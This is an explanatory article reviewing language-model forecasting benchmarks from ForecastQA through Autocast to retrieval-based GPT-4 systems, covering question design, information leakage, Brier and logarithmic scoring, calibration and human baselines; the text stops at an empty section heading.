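# How forecasting benchmarks for language models have changed since ForecastQA

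## What makes a question a test of forecasting, and how is an answer scored?

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about events whose outcomes the forecaster cannot know when answering, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a language model can predict events, not only recall them. An ordinary quiz cannot separate the two abilities, because the answers may be in the model's training text. The earliest dataset of this kind for language models is *FORECASTQA* by Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020), with 10,392 questions that crowdworkers wrote from news articles. Later benchmarks took their questions from forecasting competition websites or generated them from news reports. The newest ones test models on events that have not happened yet.

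Most of this work concerns judgmental forecasting, which *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from statistical forecasting. A statistical forecaster fits a model to a series of past numbers, such as monthly inflation, and extends it. This works best when data are plentiful and the process that produces them changes little. A judgmental forecaster weighs many kinds of evidence, including historical precedent and recent news, and states a probability, so the method can be used for events that have few precedents. Some benchmarks cover both kinds of forecasting, mixing news events with questions about stock prices or temperatures.

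### The parts of a question

One of the questions Halawi and colleagues collected comes from Metaculus, a website whose users post probabilities for future events. It reads: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?"

A short background follows the question. SpaceX had received a launch licence for its Starship rocket on 14 April and had called off an attempt on 17 April because of a frozen valve. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had written that the company would try again in a few days. The resolution criteria, which are the rules for settling the answer, follow the background. The answer would be Yes if the rocket rose from the pad in one piece and on its own engines before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. Starship lifted off on 20 April and blew up minutes later. The answer was still Yes because the rocket exploded in the air, whereas an explosion on the pad would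 have meant No.

Each question also has three dates. The begin date, here 17 April, is the day the platform published the question. The close date, here 30 April, is the last day it would accept forecasts. The resolve date, here 20 April, is the day the question was resolved, meaning its answer was officially settled. Until the question resolved, the platform kept a crowd forecast, a running combination of its users' forecasts, which moved between about 65% and 79% and stood at 73% on launch day.

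The early resolve date reveals the answer. A question of the form "Will this happen by that date?" can resolve early only as Yes, because a No has to wait for the deadline. Anyone who learned on 21 April that the question had already resolved could have answered it correctly without knowing anything about rockets.

Platforms also carry unsuitable questions. Halawi and colleagues had a language model flag these, and gave it "Will I finish my homework tonight?" and "Heads or tails" as examples. The homework question is about the future, but only its author has any evidence to weigh, and nobody has any for a coin toss.

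### Backtests and live benchmarks

The Starship question tested forecasting for a Metaculus user on 18 April 2023, but it tests memory for a model whose training data include that week's news. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for each model, which is the date when its training data supposedly end. An event can test the model's ability to forecast only if it happens after that date.

The safest procedure is a live benchmark, which collects forecasts before the outcomes exist and scores them later. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, takes open questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. It records the models' probabilities at scheduled times and scores them once the events have resolved. However, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language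 Model Forecasters* that such an evaluation can last months or years, by which time the models being tested may be out of date.

Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they take questions that have already resolved, pick a date before the outcome, and give the model only information from before that date. Halawi and colleagues used test questions published from 1 June 2023 onwards, after the training cutoffs of the models in their system, and fetched news articles only up to each simulated forecast date. A backtest gives its result immediately, but its reliability depends on keeping later information from the model. That information can leak in through search results, training data newer than the stated cutoff, or the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues treat only a model's release date as a strict limit on what its training data can contain.

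### The Brier score

A probability is awkward to mark. If a forecaster says 80% and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. Meteorologists met the problem long before computer scientists did, and the usual solution comes from a paper on weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* by Brier (1950). Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of the forecast is

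(p − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Metaculus crowd, at 73% on the morning of the Starship launch, earned about 0.07.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and considers reporting some other number p. The score that the forecaster should expect is

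S(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is zero only at p = q, and since the second derivative is 2, the point is a minimum. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability he or she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Rearranging the same expression gives S(p) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty and remains even when the report is honest. The second is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q. Someone who believes the probability is 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting either 100% or 60% raises the expected score to 0.20.

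Plain distance from the outcome, |p − o|, might seem simpler, but it does not have this property. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. For anyone who believes 80%, the line falls all the way to p = 1, so the best move is to claim certainty. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, work through this case while dealing with a real drawback of the Brier score, namely that hardly anyone has a feel for squared probabilities. Their remedy, now the headline figure on the ForecastBench leaderboard, is the Brier Index:

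Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

On the Brier Index, perfect foresight scores 100% and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51%, so the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper but withdrew the claim after readers objected, because on a single question the index depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. This has little effect in practice. In their simulation, the incentive to misreport almost disappears by ten independent questions, and because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging, models rank in the same order on the Brier Index as on the Brier score.

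Older results need converting before they can be compared with newer ones. Jin and colleagues summed the squared errors over all the answer options of a question, so a yes-or-no question contributes one error for Yes and an equal one for No, which doubles the score. The 80% forecast scores 0.08 if it is right and 1.28 if it is wrong, a 50% forecast scores 0.50, and the worst possible score is 2. One of their models, BERT-Large answering without any news articles, scored 0.447 on yes-or-no questions, which is about 0.22 on the newer scale. Halving does not work for their four-option questions, where a forecast of 25% on each option scores 0.75.

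### The logarithmic score and accuracy

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero, so here higher is better. The 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. This rule is also strictly proper, since the derivative of the expected score, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

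The two rules differ in how much they penalize wrong forecasts made with near certainty. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a wrong forecast of 99.9% gets almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a wrong forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. Researchers usually limit the range of probabilities to prevent that. For example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept them between 0.1% and 99.9% in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

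Penalizing confident errors heavily becomes a problem when the recorded answer is wrong, as sometimes happens with both platforms and automatic systems. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one method of resolving questions by web search. They then consider a forecaster who knows every true probability, on questions whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, when a share η of the answers is wrong. Although the logarithmic score is strictly proper, this forecaster improves its score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1/(1 + 2η), even when the true probability is more extreme. With 5% of the answers wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%.

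Accuracy, the measure most familiar from other tests of language models, treats every forecast of 50% or more as a Yes and every lower one as a No, and counts how many are correct. Li, Li and Cong (2026) object in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that this makes forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same prediction. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40, where lower is better. Forecasters scored on accuracy lose nothing by reporting their honest probability, but they gain nothing either, because any number on the same side of 50% scores equally well. Accuracy is also close to useless for rare events, because a forecaster who always says No will nearly always be correct.

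The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the most accurate model (60.1%) had a Brier score of 0.589 on their doubled scale, while a simpler model with 57.6% accuracy had the best Brier score, 0.543.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. To measure this, researchers group forecasts of similar probability into bins and calculate the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

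Good calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a benchmark that asks whether each one will become pope. The first forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. One of the 100 is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster has followed church politics and gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners is elected, so 20% of the forecasts made at 10% come true, and none of those made at 0.5% do. The second forecaster is less well calibrated than the first but clearly more useful.

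| | 1% for every cardinal | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The Brier score is (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 for the uniform forecast and (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100 for the informed one. Both proper scores therefore favor the informed forecaster, though the absolute difference in Brier score is tiny.

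Part of the effect comes from using a single conclave. At most one of five front-runners can be elected, so the observed frequency in their bin can only be 0% or 20%. A forecaster who gives each of them 10% can't look well calibrated in that bin, however sound the judgment. But Paleka and colleagues note that the same thing can happen with unrelated questions.

The Murphy decomposition, a standard breakdown of the Brier score, explains the difference. It takes the uncertainty in the outcomes, adds a penalty for poor calibration, and subtracts a credit for discrimination, meaning how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. (Statisticians call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to how a question resolves.) The uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The uniform forecast has no penalty or credit, so it scores 0.0099. The informed forecast has a penalty of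 0.0005 and a credit of 0.0019, so it scores 0.0085.

Real results show the same split. On 1,367 events in Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that the model Llama 4 Scout had a lower calibration error than the market prices (0.060 against 0.069) but a worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187).

### What an average hides

The Brier score has its own weakness when a benchmark mixes common events with rare ones. The base rate of a type of event is how often it happens. A forecaster who always reports the base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). That score is 0.25 when the base rate is 50% but only 0.0475 when it is 5%, which leaves very little room for improvement on rare events.

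Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions about rare events, such as disasters, that each have a 5% chance of happening, and 50 about events as uncertain as coin tosses, such as close elections. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses, for an average Brier score of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, for an average of (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.099. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster beats the first.

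The logarithmic score narrows this gap. Suppose the second forecaster reaches 0.15 by putting about 61% on the correct side of every coin-toss question. Averaged over all 100 questions, both forecasters then improve on the base rates by about 0.10. Which weighting is better depends on whether the user of the forecasts cares more about earthquakes or elections.

Strictly proper rules also produce different results when developers train models on them. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, under five such rules and tested the results on 965 questions. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score (0.1648), and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error (0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier-trained model). The Brier scores of those two models differed by only 0.0005, while both improved on the untrained model's 0.1861 by about 0.021, so the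 choice of rule seems to have affected the pattern of the errors more than their size.

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether a series of tosses will favour heads or tails by two to one. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, which earns a logarithmic score of −0.69 whichever way the hidden coin fell. A forecaster who gives heads 67% every time gets −0.64 if the series favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails, which is worse on average. But if the series is long and one forecaster bets on each side, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. An election can affect hundreds of questions at once in the same way, so the top forecasters on a long leaderboard may owe their rank partly to a lucky bet.

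### Yardsticks

A Brier score depends so heavily on the questions that it means little without a baseline. The weakest baseline is a guess of 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. A constant forecast equal to the base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes, is harder to beat. Li and colleagues gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without any news, and compared their scores with that constant forecast. On the later questions, the constant forecast scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is better than guessing 50% but worse than the constant forecast.

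The crowd forecast is a much stronger baseline, although platforms compute it in different ways. Metaculus takes a weighted median in which recent forecasts count for more. On a prediction market, the forecast is the price, so a contract that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes and trades at 73 cents implies a probability of 73%. On the 914 test questions of Halawi and colleagues, the crowd scored 0.149 and the best model without access to news scored 0.208. A model's forecast has to be compared with a crowd forecast made at the same time, because forecasts generally improve as the event approaches.

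The strongest human baseline is the superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Kučinskas and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026, after adjusting for question difficulty. This score is not directly comparable with the crowd's 0.149, because the two groups answered different questions. Market prices alone scored 0.187 on Prophet Arena, where about three quarters of the questions were about sports events.

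## What did ForecastQA ask, and did its questions need forecasting?

Before ForecastQA, most programs that predicted world events worked from databases that store each event as a short coded record, rather than reading questions. Two of the best-known databases are ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), which both draw on huge volumes of news. *xERTE* (2020) gives an example of an ICEWS record, (Barack Obama, visit, Malaysia, 2014-02-19), which lists who acted, what they did, to whom, and when.

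Researchers turn such a record into a prediction problem by deleting one part. The program might have to name the country in (Barack Obama, visit, ?, 2014-02-19), or the action in (Barack Obama, ?, Malaysia, 2014-02-19). If the program can also use later records, it is only filling gaps in a history. For the task to count as forecasting, Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026), in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, require that every training record be older than every test record, and that during the test the program have no access to anything from the test record's own date or later.

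Answers drawn from coded records are easy to mark because each is one item from a fixed list, but the list limits what questions can be asked. The ICEWS codebook has just over 250 codes for actions. The part of GDELT used in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion with Time-sensitive Relations in Hypercomplex Space* (2024) holds about 2 million records but only 500 entities and 20 kinds of relation. Some events do not fit the format. A database of two-party records has to split a joint trade deal between China, Japan and South Korea into pairs, and then, as Ahrabian and colleagues point out, nobody can tell it from three separate deals. About a quarter of the events in their own dataset, which they built from POLECAT, a database designed to succeed ICEWS, involve groups like this.

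Their results also suggest that a program can predict coded events fairly well with little knowledge of the world. They gave nine language models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, a list of past events and asked for the missing action. When the list contained only events that shared a participant with the test event, a simple heuristic beat all nine models (43.3% against 40.6% for the best model, in one version of the test). Shuffling the names of the countries and people changed the models' scores by at most 2.3 points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on patterns in the records.

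Script learning, another forerunner, tests knowledge of how everyday events usually unfold. For example, a program trained on many stories in which a customer enters a restaurant, orders, eats and pays has to pick the step that is missing or comes next. The task involves no particular customer or date, so it cannot test whether a program can predict what a government will do in September.

### How the questions were made

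Jin and colleagues kept the time limit from the work on coded events but used questions in ordinary English instead of codes. Each question is either yes-or-no or multiple choice with four options. Each also has a timestamp, and the forecaster may read only news articles from before that date. The articles come from a collection of 509,776 published between 2015 and 2019.

Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, wrote each question from one 2019 article. Suppose a worker received a report dated 17 September 2019 that a central bank had cut its interest rate. The worker would write a question about the event and its correct answer, add a time phrase such as "in September 2019", and, for a four-option question, make up three wrong answers (distractors). ForecastQA then set the question's timestamp to the first day of the article's month, here 1 September, so a model could read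 everything in the collection up to 31 August but not the article itself.

Moving the timestamp back to the start of the month keeps out other reports of the same event. If the limit were 16 September, a story from the 15th about the bank's plans, or about the cut itself, could reveal the answer. But the timestamp is never more than 30 days before the article, so ForecastQA cannot measure how well a model predicts events a year ahead. The timestamp also doesn't help if the article reports something that was already settled. A September article may mention a decision from July, and a model can answer a question about that decision with a good search, without forecasting.

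Three annotators checked each question, and the researchers then removed 31% of the questions. That left 10,392, so the crowdworkers must have written about 15,000. Of the remaining questions, 5,903 are yes-or-no and 4,489 have four options.

Unlike the Starship question from Metaculus, the finished questions have no background paragraph or resolution criteria. The hidden article takes the place of both, which is fine for checking the answer but doesn't help a forecaster who cannot see it.

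### How BERT and people scored

The strongest language model that Jin and colleagues tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Unlike a chatbot, BERT needs further training on examples of each task. They trained it on ForecastQA questions with their answers, so that it could give a probability to each option. They tested it without any articles (closed-book), with articles from before the question's timestamp, and with the hidden article itself.

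| Who answered | What they could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Nothing | about 39% |
| BERT | Nothing | 57.6% |
| BERT, best system | Articles from before the timestamp | 60.1% |
| People | The same articles | 71.2% |
| People | Anything found by date-limited search | 79.4% |
| BERT | The hidden article | 76.9% |

About 57% of the questions have two options and 43% have four, so random guessing is correct about 39% of the time (0.57 × 50% + 0.43 × 25%).

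Far stronger models have since replaced BERT, but these results are still useful for judging the questions. BERT missed 23% of the questions even when given the hidden article, which should contain the answer. Some of those misses were probably reading failures, and others may be due to flawed questions. Either way, a good part of BERT's error rate in the forecasting test does not come from the difficulty of predicting the future. People using date-limited search even scored slightly higher than BERT did with the article. The 19-point gap between people and the best forecasting system is therefore partly a gap in reading ability.

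### Why the news helped so little

Access to older articles raised BERT's accuracy by 2.5 points, about an eighth of the 19.3 points it gained from access to the hidden article. The 2.5-point gain could be mostly chance, because an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points on a test set of a little over a thousand questions.

This may be because the search program picked the wrong articles, because BERT could not draw conclusions from the right ones, or because the news from before the timestamp contained few clues. People reading the same articles got 71.2%, about 11 points more than BERT, which counts against the last explanation, although they may have used knowledge of their own. Jin and colleagues did not test people without articles, which would have helped to show how much that knowledge contributed.

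The Brier scores make retrieval look worse. On the doubled scale that Jin and colleagues used, a uniform guess over the whole mix of questions scores

0.57 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61.

The most accurate system had a Brier score of 0.589, barely better than guessing, and closed-book BERT did better, at 0.543. Reading the news made the model correct slightly more often but made its probabilities worse, as happens when a model becomes more confident without becoming much more accurate. A forecaster with 60.1% accuracy who claimed certainty every time would score about 0.80. Closed-book BERT scored 0.447 on yes-or-no questions, only modestly better than the 0.50 for guessing. Its overall score implies about 0.67 on the four-option questions, where guessing scores 0.75.

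### What closed-book BERT could have known

BERT scored about 18 points above chance without any articles to read. Google had trained it on books and Wikipedia before any of the events in the questions took place, so it must have relied on something other than knowledge of the outcomes.

Part of this may have been real forecasting. Training on an encyclopedia gives a model base rates, such as that sitting presidents usually finish their terms and that some teams win more often than others. Human forecasters use base rates too, and a benchmark should reward their use.

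The rest could have come from the way the questions were written. BERT was trained on thousands of ForecastQA questions and could have learned the crowdworkers' habits. If workers tended to make wrong options vaguer than right ones, or to write more questions with one answer than the other, a model could score higher without knowing anything about the subject. Writing questions from news also slants them. Paleka and colleagues, discussing later datasets in which language models write questions from news, observe that journalists report mostly what happened and seldom write about dull things that predictably didn't happen. The same problem arises when people write the questions, because a worker who starts from an article starts from an event that occurred, and often from a detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand.

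The published accuracies do not show how much of the 18 points came from each of these two sources. Testing a model on the answer options alone would help, because any score above chance would have to come from the options. Most of BERT's advantage over guessing did not depend on following the news. Anyone using ForecastQA to measure how well a system gathers evidence and updates on it would therefore be relying on a small gain in accuracy on top of a large gain that is unexplained.

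### Were the questions any good?

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made the harshest criticism in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, which introduced Autocast, a rival dataset of questions from forecasting platforms. They called ForecastQA's questions "often nonsensical or ambiguous" and blamed its use of crowdworkers with no forecasting experience. One of their examples begins "To how many people will the Representative of an internet speak" and gives a deadline of September 2019. The hidden article presumably explained who this representative was, but without it a reader cannot understand the question well enough to forecast an answer.

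Their other example is "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" The question is grammatical, has an answer, and is phrased as a forecast, with a future tense and a date. But the fact in it dates from 2016, three years before the timestamp, so the only thing left to predict is whether some journalist would mention it in a particular month.

Both questions had passed the three annotators' checks, so the checks clearly let some bad questions through, though it is harder to say how many. Zou and colleagues write that a "high percentage" have these problems, but they give no figure alongside the claim, and they were presenting a competing dataset. The annotators did reject nearly a third of the questions the crowdworkers wrote.

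The human scores give a rough estimate of how many questions were meaningless. If people answered every sound question correctly and could only guess on the meaningless ones, getting 39% of those right, their overall score of 79.4% means that at most about a third of the questions were meaningless. The true share would be lower if they also got some sound questions wrong, as they surely did. It could be higher if people can guess the answer to a badly written question from its wording, which is plausible for the one about volunteers. So the scores rule out a mostly meaningless dataset, but they are consistent with a "high percentage" of defective questions. Finding the actual share would require reading a random sample and counting the defective questions.

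### The human baseline

The human scores also have problems. Jin and colleagues gave 150 questions to seven graduate students after the events had taken place. They asked the students to ignore anything they knew from after a question's timestamp, and to skip the question if they couldn't. The students skipped 28.3% on average, which leaves about 108 questions per person.

Skipping removes the answers that a student clearly remembered, but not vague impressions, such as a feeling that one candidate sounds more like a prime minister than another. Zou and colleagues call the baseline unrealistic because the students answered in retrospect. The students had a milder form of a problem that Zou and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper. Nobody today can practise forecasting by estimating the chance of a Soviet collapse as of 1980, because everybody knows what happened.

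This would make the human scores too high, but skipping questions could have made them too low. Students presumably skipped the best-known events, and if those were also the easiest to forecast, the remaining questions were harder than average. It is unclear which effect was larger. The sample is also small, and even with no skipping, 150 questions give a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

The higher score, 79.4%, has another weakness because the students could search the web themselves, with Google set to return only pages from before the timestamp. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. Pages with an old date can contain new text, and the search engine ranks even truly old pages using later information. A student looking up a 2019 event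 could therefore have found the important articles at the top because the event had happened. Some of the 8-point advantage over students who read the supplied articles may come from that, and some from being able to choose their own search terms.

The students' 71.2% is the fairer comparison with BERT, since both had the same articles. But it comes from seven students with some memory of the period, so it doesn't measure how well experienced forecasters could have done in 2019, and beating it wouldn't show that a system could match them.

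### Why newer models cannot take the test

Jin and colleagues deliberately left BERT's better successors out of their experiments, including RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa's training text includes news articles from as late as February 2019, and the earliest timestamp in ForecastQA is 1 January 2019. RoBERTa could therefore have been trained on reports of events it would have had to predict.

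The caution was sensible, but it meant that ForecastQA could not be used to test the best models even when it first appeared. The problem has grown since then, because RoBERTa's overlap covered only about two months of news, while the training data of any current large model extend years past the last question. A high score today would mostly show that the model learned about the events of 2019 in training, or that it is good at guessing what crowdworkers had in mind.

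Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore answers they may have seen in training. They gave nine models questions from Metaculus tournaments and instructed them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data than on questions about later events. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. They suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would probably work poorly on ForecastQA, whose questions all come from press reports.

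A cleaner solution is to train a model without the later text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* did this in 2025 with two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *DatedGPT* (2026) added twelve models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from before its cutoff year. The DatedGPT model with only pre-2024 data made up a wrong answer when asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025, as we would expect if its training data contained nothing about the product. A similar model with only pre-2019 data could be tested fairly on ForecastQA, but it would be small by current standards, so its score would be weak evidence of what the leading systems can do.

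Researchers could still use such a series to estimate directly how many points on ForecastQA come from memory. They could compare the closed-book scores of two models of the same size and design, one trained on data ending in 2018 and the other on data ending in 2020. The two projects disagree about how much knowledge of the future matters, at least in finance: *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports a modest effect on predictions of stock returns, while *DatedGPT* reports a clear one.

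## What changed when questions came from forecasting platforms?

Unlike ForecastQA's questions, those from forecasting platforms make sense without a hidden article and come with human forecasts made before the event. Platforms rank or pay users for accuracy, so they have to publish the rules for settling each question before anyone answers. Most question writers have forecasting experience, and on Metaculus moderators check their work. Metaculus also records the crowd forecast each day, so researchers don't have to get a human baseline by asking students to disregard what they know about 2019.

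The crowd forecast is a demanding standard. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users was consistently better than that of the best 5, 10 or up to 30 users. Two other tournament sites calculate the crowd forecast differently. Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of forecasts, and INFER gives more weight to users with good records.

### Autocast

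Autocast contains 6,707 questions, all that Zou and colleagues could collect from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Some are true/false, some are multiple choice ("How many vacancies will arise on the U.S. Supreme Court in 2021?"), and some ask for a number or a date, such as when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen. Nearly half had not resolved, and a few of those concern events decades away. A model can train on unresolved questions, with the crowd forecast in place of the missing answer, but it cannot be tested on them, so the test set consists of 907 resolved questions.

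Machine learning researchers usually split their data into training and test sets at random, but a random split of forecasting questions can reveal answers. For example, a training question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill reveals that he won the 2020 election, which may be the subject of a test question. Zou and colleagues therefore split their questions by date, and every test question resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

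They also balanced the true/false questions so that a model could not score well by favouring one answer. They used GPT-3 to rewrite questions as their negations and checked the results by hand. For example, "Will the bill pass?" would become "Will the bill fail to pass?", with the opposite answer, so a model that always answers No gets 50%. Adding the negated questions raised the number of resolved test items from 907 to 1,292. Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, count 775 true/false items among them, so those items must come from about 390 different questions. An accuracy of 65% then has a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 for 775 separate questions.

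Zou and colleagues assembled more than 200 GB of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022 and sorted them by publication date. They tested two systems with access to these articles. FiD Static takes the ten most relevant articles from the whole time a question was open and gives one answer. FiD Temporal takes the most relevant article from each day and updates its forecast daily. Both build on T5, a Google language model whose training data end before 2020, so T5 could not have learned the answers from that data. The table gives results for the largest version of each model. The numerical error is the average distance from the right answer, as a percentage of the range the question allows.

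| | True/false accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| T5, no articles | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| FiD Static | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| FiD Temporal | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5% |
| Crowd | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5% |

News helped more here than it had helped BERT on ForecastQA, adding 5.4 points on true/false questions and 9 on multiple choice. The smallest models gained much less on true/false questions (0.7 points for FiD Static), which suggests that the larger ones were better at using the news.

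The crowd's records were also useful for training. FiD Static learned only from outcomes, and its calibration error was 40%. FiD Temporal learned to predict the average of the outcome and the crowd's forecast for each day, and its error was 17%, against 8% for the crowd itself. Since FiD Temporal was no more accurate on true/false questions, it probably didn't know more about the events. It had learned from the crowd how uncertain to be. (For numerical questions, Zou and colleagues made a separate training set, IntervalQA.)

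### What the 92% measures

The crowd's 92.4% is the accuracy of its last forecast before each question closed, when many questions were nearly settled. Zou and colleagues found that, on questions open for at least two months, the crowd's accuracy rose steadily up to the day of resolution. The 27-point gap between the crowd and FiD Static was therefore measured when the crowd had the most information, and the gap a month earlier could be quite different.

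The comparison with the crowd was fair to the models, which could also read news up to the day a question closed or resolved. But near the deadline, the score largely measures how well a forecaster can find and understand an article that describes the current situation. The crowd was far better at this than the models of 2022.

One example question in *AutoCast++* could be answered by reading a retrieved article, with almost no forecasting. It asked how many hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between 5 July and 30 November 2019. Yan and colleagues' system retrieved an article from 29 November that looked back on the season and named two Category 5 hurricanes, Dorian and Lorenzo, and the correct answer was two.

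The system used GPT-3 to rate each article's relevance and summarize it, and gave priority to articles published when human accuracy on the question was rising fastest, usually near the end of the question's run. Accuracy on Autocast rose to 67.9% on true/false questions and 44.1% on multiple choice. Most of the improvement came from the choice of articles and the summaries. In the smallest model, relevance ratings and summaries alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 42.1%.

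Autocast (2022) also had a prize competition, which took entries until April 2023 and ranked each team by its best submission. According to Halawi and colleagues, no system came close to the human forecasters.

### A system that searches, reasons and averages

By the time Halawi and colleagues began their tests, the leading models' training data extended past the date of Autocast's last question. They collected 48,754 questions from five platforms (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER and the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold), along with about 7 million user forecasts. They removed questions that were badly defined or had attracted few forecasts or little trading, and split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones. They also discarded any question that opened before 1 June 2023 and resolved after it, so that all training questions had resolved before that date and all test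 questions had opened after it. This left 5,516 questions, including 914 for testing.

The two main models in their system came out in November 2023, so later rounds of training could have added facts from after the stated knowledge cutoffs. To check, they asked both models about 20 major events from June to September 2023. Every response was either a form of "I don't know" or made up, so the check found no sign of newer facts.

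The system has three stages. In the first, a language model writes search queries for the question and for sub-questions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the state of the economy as well as the polls. The system sends the queries to two news services, and GPT-3.5 rates each article from its title and first 250 words. The system discards the irrelevant articles, summarizes the rest, and passes the 15 most relevant summaries to the next stage.

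In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the question and the summaries. Its instructions are to restate the question, give arguments for Yes and for No, weigh them, and make a first forecast. It then has to consider whether it is too confident and how often such things happen, and adjust. A second version of GPT-4 forecasts without these instructions, because Halawi and colleagues had trained it on examples of successful reasoning. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning on older questions and kept 13,253 whose forecasts beat the crowd's but differed from it by no more than 15 points. Without that limit, the training would have rewarded overconfidence, since a forecast of 99% beats a crowd's 80% whenever the event happens.

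The last stage takes a trimmed mean of six forecasts, three from each version of GPT-4. A trimmed mean is an average that gives less weight to extreme values.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best bare model (GPT-4, no articles) | 0.208 |
| System without the specially trained model | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system and crowd, averaged with four times the weight on the crowd | 0.146 |

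The full system closed about half of the gap between the bare model and the crowd. Most of the improvement came from news articles. Without articles or special training, the system scored 0.206 using the same prompts and averaging, hardly better than the bare model. Adding articles lowered the score to 0.186, and the special training lowered it by another 0.007.

### Choosing the forecast dates

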